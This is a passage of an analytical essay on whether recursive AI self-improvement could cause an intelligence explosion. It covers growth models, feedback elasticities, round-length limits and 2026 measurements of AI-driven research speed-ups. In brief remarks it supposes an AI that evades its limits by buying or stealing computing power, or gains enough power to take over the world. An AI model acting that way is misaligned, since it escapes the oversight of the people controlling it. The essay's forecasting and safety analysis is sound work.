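
A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r shows how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. When A doubles, growth becomes 2^r times as fast, but the next doubling has twice as far to go. It therefore takes 2 / 2^r, or 2^(1 − r), times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the rest follow from r:

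| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 years | 22.6 years | 75 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 years | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 years | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 17 hours | just under 2 years |

With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a general limit on this time, A₀^(1 − r) / (k(r − 1)), where A₀ is the starting level. Here A₀ is 1 and k is about 0.65, so the formula also gives about 7.7 years. With r at or below 1, capability never becomes infinite in finite time.

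Hardly anyone expects a real AI to reach infinite capability. If the equation gives an infinite result, some factor it leaves out must limit growth before that date. An exponent below 1 still allows fast progress. With r = 0.8, capability rises about a thousandfold in 20 years. Ord points out that AI research could become dangerously fast even if the curve kept its present shape but ran ten times as fast, since every year would then bring a decade of progress.

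Where might r come from? In a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, progress depends on the number of researchers and on how hard new ideas are to find:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. β is above 0, because the easiest ideas go first. If L is a fixed number of people, r is just 1 − β, so growth slows. But suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, and A measures how efficiently they use it. Doubling A then doubles the research labour, which adds λ to the exponent:

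r = 1 + λ − β

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means the extra labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. For example, with β = 0.6 and λ = 0.8, r is 1.2. If duplication is worse and λ is only 0.4, r is 0.8. With a fixed number of human researchers, r would be 0.4 in both cases.

A well-known forecast based on an exponent above 1 expired in November 2026. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve with an exponent of about 2 to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two millennia. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, explains that population was then doubling about every 30 years, and that on the curve this doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025, before population became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was chosen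 as a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

The curve stayed close to the actual population until the 1990s, by which time families in most of the world were having fewer children. Even a fit to two thousand years of data did not show that the process would continue, and AI researchers would have to estimate r from a few years of data. But the curve did describe a roughly twentyfold rise in population before it failed, and a similar curve for AI could describe a very large rise in capability before something stopped the rise.

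### Yudkowsky's question about reinvestment

The growth equation does not explain why an intelligent system should have one exponent and not another. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treated this as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment". David Chalmers had stated the key assumption as a "proportionality thesis", the thesis that an increase in a designer's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

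Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one. In Fermi's pile the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

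Yudkowsky then set out three positions on what happens when an AI reinvests its intelligence. In the "fizzle", returns are below one, because many problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. If an AI starts with 100 units of work and the return is the natural logarithm of the work it puts in, the first round returns 4.61 units. Reinvesting these raises the return to 4.65, and after that it barely changes. In Yudkowsky's scenario for this position, AI is too expensive to replace most skilled workers. That scenario has held up poorly, since agents already do some research for a small fraction of a researcher's wage, but diminishing returns could still set in at a higher level of ability.

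In the "combustion" scenario, returns on reinvested gains are slightly above one. Intelligent people throughout the world economy reinvest what they discover, and the economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this view, no single AI matters much beside billions of people, and AI gradually speeds up growth as it becomes cheaper. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this position to the economist Robin Hanson, who had predicted that the economy might eventually take between a month and a year to double.

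Yudkowsky defended the third position, the "explosion". He argued that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so big gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder. He also argued that human inventors could never use their discoveries to make their own brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own mind directly.

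The last point is a good reason to doubt that economic history sets an upper limit for AI. The argument from evolution is weaker, as Yudkowsky partly acknowledged by calling his version "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection is not self-improvement, and an engineer may run out of easy improvements much sooner or much later than natural selection did.

Yudkowsky was also careful not to claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. Unlike uranium bricks, which do not push a control rod back out, an AI may look for a way around whatever limits it, for instance by buying or stealing more computing power. A temporary obstacle is therefore less reassuring than it would be in a reactor.

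### When feedback sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks the question into quantities that companies could measure. The basic measure is algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation it takes to reach a given level of capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700.

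Efficiency affects its own growth through two loops. In the direct loop, existing methods make new ones easier or harder to find. In the core loop, better methods produce a more capable AI, which then finds more methods. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. The total strength is

E = a + b × c

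where a is the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of new improvements, b is the effect of efficiency on capability, and c is the effect of capability on the rate of new improvements. The two links in the core loop multiply because they act in sequence. If efficiency rises by 1 percent, capability rises by b percent, and that raises the rate of improvement by b × c percent. The loops add together because both act on the same rate.

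Proportional growth accelerates only if E is greater than one. Proportional growth is the rate of improvement divided by the level already reached, so when the level rises by 1 percent, proportional growth increases only if the rate of improvement rises by more than 1 percent. If E is constant, it equals the exponent r in the growth equation.

In two made-up cases, a is 0.4 and b is 0.8. If a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up improvement by 0.5 percent, then E = 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and progress slows unless people add more labour or compute. If the same gain speeds up improvement by 1 percent, then E = 0.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, and progress accelerates by itself.

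A feedback loop is therefore not enough. Chan and colleagues note that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the direct effect is well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors, which have needed increasing research effort to keep growing steadily. They estimate that the AI loop is also still below one in 2026, though it is getting stronger.

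The three skills fit into the same formula. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a 1 percent gain in efficiency makes an AI 1.4 percent better at mathematics, 0.7 percent better at experimental science and 0.3 percent better at resource allocation. Suppose also that research speeds up in proportion to overall ability, and that the direct effect is still 0.4. For the AI with scores of 10, 10 and 1, the rule for combining skills decides the outcome:

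| Rule | Core loop | Total, E | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.80 | 1.20 | accelerates |
| Harmonic mean | 0.43 | 0.83 | slows |
| Strict bottleneck | 0.30 | 0.70 | slows |

Under the geometric mean, a gain in any skill counts equally, so rapid progress in mathematics makes up for slow progress in allocation. Under the harmonic mean, about five sixths of the weight falls on allocation because it is the weakest skill. Whether gains in skill compound therefore depends heavily on how fast the weakest important skill improves, and spectacular results in the strongest skill may be little evidence of compounding.

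The total can also change as the AI improves. If all three skills start out equal, the harmonic mean gives them equal weight, and E starts at 1.2. Mathematics then improves faster than the other two, and the weight shifts towards allocation. By the time efficiency has tripled, E has fallen to about 1 and the acceleration has ended.

Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and give two other ways it could happen. The first is that AI may be able to improve only part of the training process. If training has two steps that cost the same and AI can improve only one, the total cost can fall by at most half. The second is that some methods are close to a natural limit. A program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. The researchers list human judgment, data and several uses of compute as possible bottlenecks.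 A more capable model could ease some of these by earning its company money to buy more chips and data. This adds further feedback loops, which are probably slower than the ones in software.

### How long each round takes

The growth equation and the elasticity condition both treat improvement as continuous, but real improvement comes in rounds, and the length of each round strongly affects the speed of growth. In Fermi's pile, for example, the reaction doubled only every two minutes because some of the neutrons came out late. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had given the same average of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

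Ord proves a theorem about the generation time, the length of one round. Capability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from those rounds add up without limit.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains have a finite total. If the second fails, capability has an upper bound however many rounds there are. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and their combined gains raise capability past every finite level.

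Generation times therefore have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total to stay finite. Generations that take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on get shorter, but their total still grows without limit, whereas 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to only 2 years. Larger gains per generation cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

Two of Ord's examples show how odd the line is between growth that reaches infinity in finite time and growth that doesn't. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a 620-digit number after about two years, but it never becomes infinite in finite time. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n. Capability rises from 1 to only about 3 after two years, yet it reaches infinity after about a century. The first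 process is far more worrying over the next few years, so although the theorem rules out one extreme shape of growth, it is a poor guide to which kinds of growth are dangerous.

### Solomonoff's example with a floor

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out an early model in which each round of improvement takes less time than the last. Computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years, and he assumed that the rate of progress was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Cheaper computers would let people buy more artificial scientists, who would make computers cheaper still.

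Solomonoff's equations reached infinity 4.62 years after the starting point if a year's spending could buy, at the starting price, artificial research capacity equal to that of the whole human computer science community. With a hundredth of that spending, it took 21.51 years, less than five times as long. He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, but he thought a hundredfold increase in research capacity was very likely within about 11 years of the starting point.

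Ord gives a simplified version. The first doubling of computing speed takes 2 years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 1 year, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many fit into 4 years. Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to build and test each new system. The first four doublings are unchanged, and every later one takes three months:

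| Years from start | Without a floor | With a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

With the floor, growth becomes an ordinary exponential, but speed still multiplies by 16 every year. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, speed would have risen only eightfold by the end of year 6. The two columns are identical for the first 3.75 years, so nobody could tell from those years' data alone whether a floor was coming.

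It seems very likely that there is a limit to how short a self-improvement loop can be. Ord estimates that loops take anywhere from seconds, for changes to scaffolding, to decades, for a new way of printing chips. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, meaning how long each loop takes. This would be a useful early indicator and should be much easier to measure than intelligence.

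### Phases and ceilings

Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to go through several phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. Then AI takes over more of the work and each round gets shorter, so the growth rate rises. When the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off. In the example with a floor on round length, the growth rate rises from year 2 until shortly before year 4, and the fast exponential follows. This sequence assumes that each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If each round instead added the same fixed amount, growth would be only linear once rounds reached their minimum length.

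The ceiling could come from several places:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead.
- **Physical resources.** The solar system has one star out of the roughly 200 billion in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
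- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far below the best use of the same computing power.
- **Training data.** Some knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on a particular situation, so the data may not contain it.
- **The starting system.** Limitations of the first AI in the series may stop the process before any of the other limits apply.

The outcome depends heavily on which limit stops the process. It might produce a very good research assistant if it stops at the last of these limits, but something close to a perfect mind if it stops at the first. During the fast exponential phase, though, the height of the ceiling has little effect on how soon the AI reaches it. At 16-fold growth a year, a ceiling a million times above the starting point takes about two and a half years longer to reach than one a thousand times above it.

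### What the equations leave out

All these models need a number for A, but researchers disagree about how to measure intelligence, including which abilities should count and how much weight each should have. Even if they agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, they would still have to decide how far apart the systems are.

In chess, the exponent r in the growth equation depends on the scale used to measure skill. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a program that gains 400 points multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten. If it gains 100 points every year, its rating grows linearly while its odds grow exponentially. r would therefore be 0 if skill were measured in Elo points and 1 if it were measured in odds, although the program and its games are the same. This contradicts Jafari and colleagues' claim that their estimate of the exponent would stay the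 same under any rescaling of individual test scores that keeps them in the same order.

Ord found that the choice of scale matters less to whether a quantity becomes infinite. A quantity becomes infinite exactly when its logarithm does. But it can stay finite on other scales. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 1 in 100 tasks to 1 in 1,000 and finally to zero. The average number of tasks between errors goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while accuracy goes from 99 percent to 99.9 percent to 100 percent. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, behaves somewhat like the number of tasks between errors. It could become infinite for an AI that was perfectly reliable at one kind of work but still poor at learning or having original ideas.

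Measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether capability will explode either. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, growth would clearly be accelerating. But if the monthly rate kept rising by 10 points, capability would still be finite on every future date. An elasticity above one is evidence for an explosion and a value below one is evidence against it, but the elasticity could change at the next level of capability.

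The models also mostly leave out people's decisions. A company could slow down to test a new system, or a government could limit compute use, and either might do so in response to the growth that the equations predict. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, and covers only the compute that runs AI researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of the measurement problem by asking whether efficiency accelerates. Efficiency has a natural unit, the amount of computation saved, and the scale chosen for capability cancels out when the two links of the core loop are multiplied. However, an explosion in efficiency is not necessarily an explosion in intelligence. It would give the AI far more computing power for the same money, which could itself be dangerous, but Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of AI good at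 work that nobody can reliably grade.

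## How strong the feedback is in 2026 and what limits it

By September 2026, researchers had enough data for a first rough test of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if nobody added researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that for progress to keep accelerating under those conditions, each extra point on the index would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimated that the actual gain since early 2025, when coding agents appeared, was about 9 percent per point and probably rising.

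### Where the 15 percent comes from

The threshold combines two estimates. One is the return to research, or how much algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows. Efficiency triples each year, according to a 2024 estimate. Staff and experimental compute at the leading laboratories grew at roughly the same rate, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1.

The other is how much efficiency adds to the index. In Epoch AI's data, models trained with three times the compute score about 7 points higher. The researchers assume that tripling efficiency has the same effect. The loop can then sustain itself only if a 7-point gain triples research effort, which is about 15 percent per point (nearer 17 if the increases compound). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to sustain the loop, the switch would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more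 productive.

The threshold moves a lot if efficiency grows at a different rate. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates, and putting each into their formula, with research effort still tripling every year, gives these results:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | pretraining, small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | pretraining, largest models | 18% |
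| 3-fold | pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | all of training | 13% |
| 10-fold | all of training | 7% |

Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Under the last estimate, the threshold would fall to a gain of 9 percent. But research effort has probably sped up as well. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort also grew tenfold a year, the threshold would return to 15 percent. Outsiders cannot settle this, because laboratories do not publish what they spend on running AI for research.

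### Where the 9 percent comes from

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released and had made them four times as productive by the release of Opus 4.8, a gain of 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold, researchers would have had to become about 12 times as productive over the same period.

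The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent thought they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (May 2026) asked technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work, rather than the amount, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent per point. Even an accurate figure for people's output would overstate the gain in research effort, which also depends on compute.

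The 9 percent figure may also be too low for late 2026, because it averages over the whole period. If productivity had stayed flat for the first eight points and quadrupled over the last eight, the recent gain would be 19 percent per point, well above the threshold. Nobody has data fine enough to rule this out. The index is too noisy to measure small steps. For example, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a margin of error from 151.5 to 158.4.

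Randomised trials would be much better evidence than polls, but they have become hard to run. An influential trial in 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower. METR began a larger trial that August, but more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, February 2026). The developers who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would have understated AI's effect.

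### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon gives a more objective measure of skill. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, which means eightfold growth a year. METR (January 2026) estimated the long-run doubling time at about 196 days, or less than fourfold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast but had become harder to measure.

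These numbers are imprecise because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long a person would take on them (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks. A 12-hour horizon also means that the model fails at half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours.

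The tasks are also skewed towards work that a computer can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two exceptions in the November tests. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of research resembles these exceptions, so an eightfold rise in time horizon does not make research eight times as fast.

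### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Anthropic's June essay on self-improvement, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, contains the most detailed figures any laboratory has published about its own work. Besides the share of code that Claude writes, Favaro and Clark report that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They call this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code rather than measuring their value.

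In a METR note (July 2026), Thomas Kwa estimated how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding, and coding combines with their other work like the geometric mean in the previous section, their output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.8. All the standard models he tried gave more than a doubling. But the calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

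By making code easier to produce, AI changes what people choose to write. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the fixes were a real benefit but did not save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time.

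The essay's most striking result comes from experiments with a fixed goal, in which Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours for a fourfold speed-up. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean real training runs will become 52 times as fast. By contrast, in OpenAI's figures from the autumn, agents still failed at most research tasks of two hours or more.

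### An outside estimate of the speed-up

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is that progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had sped up 1.9-fold. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

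METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic could cross it and still be below the 15 percent threshold, which concerns whether progress would keep speeding up without more people or compute.

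### Why faster progress is not proof of compounding

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the leading laboratories doubled or tripled their staff each year from 2023 to 2025. Such growth in compute and staff would produce fast progress even if AI gave researchers no help. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. However, new methods can also speed up progress.

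The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, before coding agents were very useful. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In another analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best.

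In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's acceleration may be a delayed version of the 2024 speedup, which was really a speedup at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed. Each company sped up once, and hardly anyone credits coding agents for OpenAI's speedup. This is a good objection to reading the graph as evidence of feedback, but it is less persuasive against METR's overall judgment, which rests partly on non-public evidence.

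Even if AI caused the whole doubling, the loop could be well below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose new chips and researchers would add 10 points of progress a year by themselves, and each point leads to another half point because better AI speeds up the research. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20 points. Progress is twice as fast, but it would fade if the company stopped adding chips and people. The 9 percent estimate implies a slightly stronger loop, at about 0.56 compared with the threshold of 1. Feedback that is substantial but cannot yet sustain itself would therefore produce roughly a doubling. A stronger loop could also produce a doubling on its way to something faster, so the doubling alone doesn't show which kind of loop it is.

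### Human judgment

In a test of research judgment described in Favaro and Clark's essay, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Models can now correct many of a researcher's mistakes, but they would often replace good decisions with worse ones if they worked alone.

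People also have to check the results. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code. The company partly addressed this with an automated reviewer, which would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

Favaro and Clark argue that progress could compound even if Claude never acquires good judgment, because people could spend nearly all their time on choosing directions and leave the rest to Claude. This would help for a while. Higher revenue also pays for more researchers, though a company cannot easily hire more of the few people with exceptional judgment.

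### Compute for experiments

Experiments already use most of a developer's research compute (about 90 percent at OpenAI in 2024). If each new idea takes a certain amount of compute to test, and AI produces far more ideas, most of them would have to wait for compute. The strength of the feedback depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily thinking can replace experiments by looking at the choices of AI companies. If the two replace each other easily, a company should shift its spending heavily towards whichever has become cheaper, but if it needs both in fixed proportions, prices should hardly affect the mix. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the results as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.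 If a useful test must be a tenth the size of the final model, better methods will shrink it only temporarily, because it will grow as the models do.

A related limit appeared in a July METR experiment, where buying more agent time was a poor substitute for better ideas, at least with models up to Opus 4.8. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many volunteers had already optimised. They found improvements cheaply at first but made little progress after a few thousand dollars per run. The Decoder reports that people had put in an estimated $250,000 worth of effort, and that METR did not test the newest models.

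Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees Anthropic's doubling as a more encouraging sign for fast progress. AI labour has already made research about twice as fast without compute holding it back, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks that he has seen economists make. He still thinks compute will plausibly become a limit somewhat later. More efficient methods would delay that point by reducing the compute each experiment needs.

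### Compute for training

Some methods help only developers with a lot of compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that better methods made pretraining 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If so, a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute might gain much less from automated research than past progress suggests.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

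C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the methods, and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further, to 1,000, adds no capability until the developer buys more compute.

The real relationship is surely less rigid. Developers may have found methods that suit large models mainly because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they could look for methods that get more from small training runs, as many university researchers already do. Nobody has much evidence on how much progress that would bring.

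### Data, chips and power

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Filtering bad text out of the training data helps a lot, but a developer seems to get that gain only once. Data for later stages of training, such as automatically graded problems, may be easier to expand, and AI can help make it. Anson Ho and colleagues, however, argued in a 2024 study that most improvements in methods let a model learn more from the same data. If so, a data shortage would ease as methods improve. Laboratories publish almost nothing about what they spend on data, so there is no good estimate of how soon a shortage could hold them back.

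Chip and power supplies are slower to expand than anything in software. The stock of AI chips is growing fast, but factories and power stations limit how fast it can grow. Local opponents in the United States also stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The usual reply to concerns about a compute shortage is that better models earn more money, which buys more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Growth this fast cannot last long. Within seven years, a company that spent $100 billion this year and tripled its spending every year would be spending more than the world's current annual output. Unless AI makes the world economy grow far faster, revenue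 can relieve a compute shortage for only a few years, though those may be the years that matter most.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so other researchers cannot check it.

### How likely an explosion is

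In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin recorded on 2 July 2026, Ord said recursive self-improvement will probably not cause an intelligence explosion, but he finds one credible. His median date is 2038 for transformative AI, which he defines as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. He could not rule out that it would arrive within nine months.

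Ord thinks the pace of growth depends largely on what kind of progress is still needed. If very advanced AI can be reached by making small changes and keeping whatever works, current models may be able to do that work, and growth could be explosive. If it takes rare creative ideas, such as the original idea of building intelligence from networks of simple units, AI has not yet shown that it can produce them. Favaro and Clark reply that such ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They are probably right about most of the past decade. But if the next big step does need a new idea, automating the work between ideas would only bring researchers sooner to the point where they need one.

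The November evidence convinced others that little time is left. In Cotra's simple extrapolation, superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz thinks AI research could be fully automated in 2027. He quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Recent progress has been faster than forecasters expected, which supports these predictions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In an August 2025 forecasting study, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines compute with efficiency, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent.

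Forecasters who underestimated the speed of progress may not have underestimated the strength of the feedback loop, though. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating with compute held fixed. He still calls an explosion "far from inevitable". Nobody has yet been able to observe what happens with compute held fixed, because every leading laboratory has kept buying more.

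## From expert skill to power over the world

Suppose an AI became better than every human expert at mathematics, experimental science and resource allocation. Premise 4 holds that these skills would also give it power outside AI research. How much power depends on what kind of AI the process produces, and people who worry about self-improvement have very different things in mind. Conitzer, whose working group could not agree on when self-improvement should go ahead, puts this down to three levels of outcome that its members were imagining:

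1. The AI is a much stronger version of today's systems. It breaks into computers and proves theorems far more easily, but it reaches the physical world only through connections that already exist, such as automated laboratories.
2. The AI acts in the physical world by itself. It runs factories that make robots, builds more factories and perhaps sends out space probes, but it still reasons in terms that people can follow.
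3. The AI thinks in concepts that people cannot grasp. Asking for their opinion of its plans would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or to Turkey.

Conitzer does not know which level to expect and isn't sure that anyone has thought much about it. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns the first level.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

An AI could get much better at improving AI while gaining little elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI itself, from broad ones, which help with a wide range of economically important tasks. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. The feedback loop would still work if a company's models got better every month at speeding up training code but no better at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

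AI research accelerates by itself if E, the total strength of its feedback loops, is above one. Broad capabilities accelerate too only if

E + s > 1

where s describes how the benefit to broad capabilities changes as AI becomes more efficient. If a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency always raises broad capability by the same percentage, s is zero and the two accelerate together. If each further gain in efficiency does less for broad capability, s is negative. This could happen if there were plenty of data for learning to optimise code but not for learning practical work.

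Suppose E is 1.2 and s is −0.3. By the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, it is growing at four times its initial rate, while broad capability is growing at half its initial rate. People inside the company would see explosive growth even as most people outside it saw progress slowing down.

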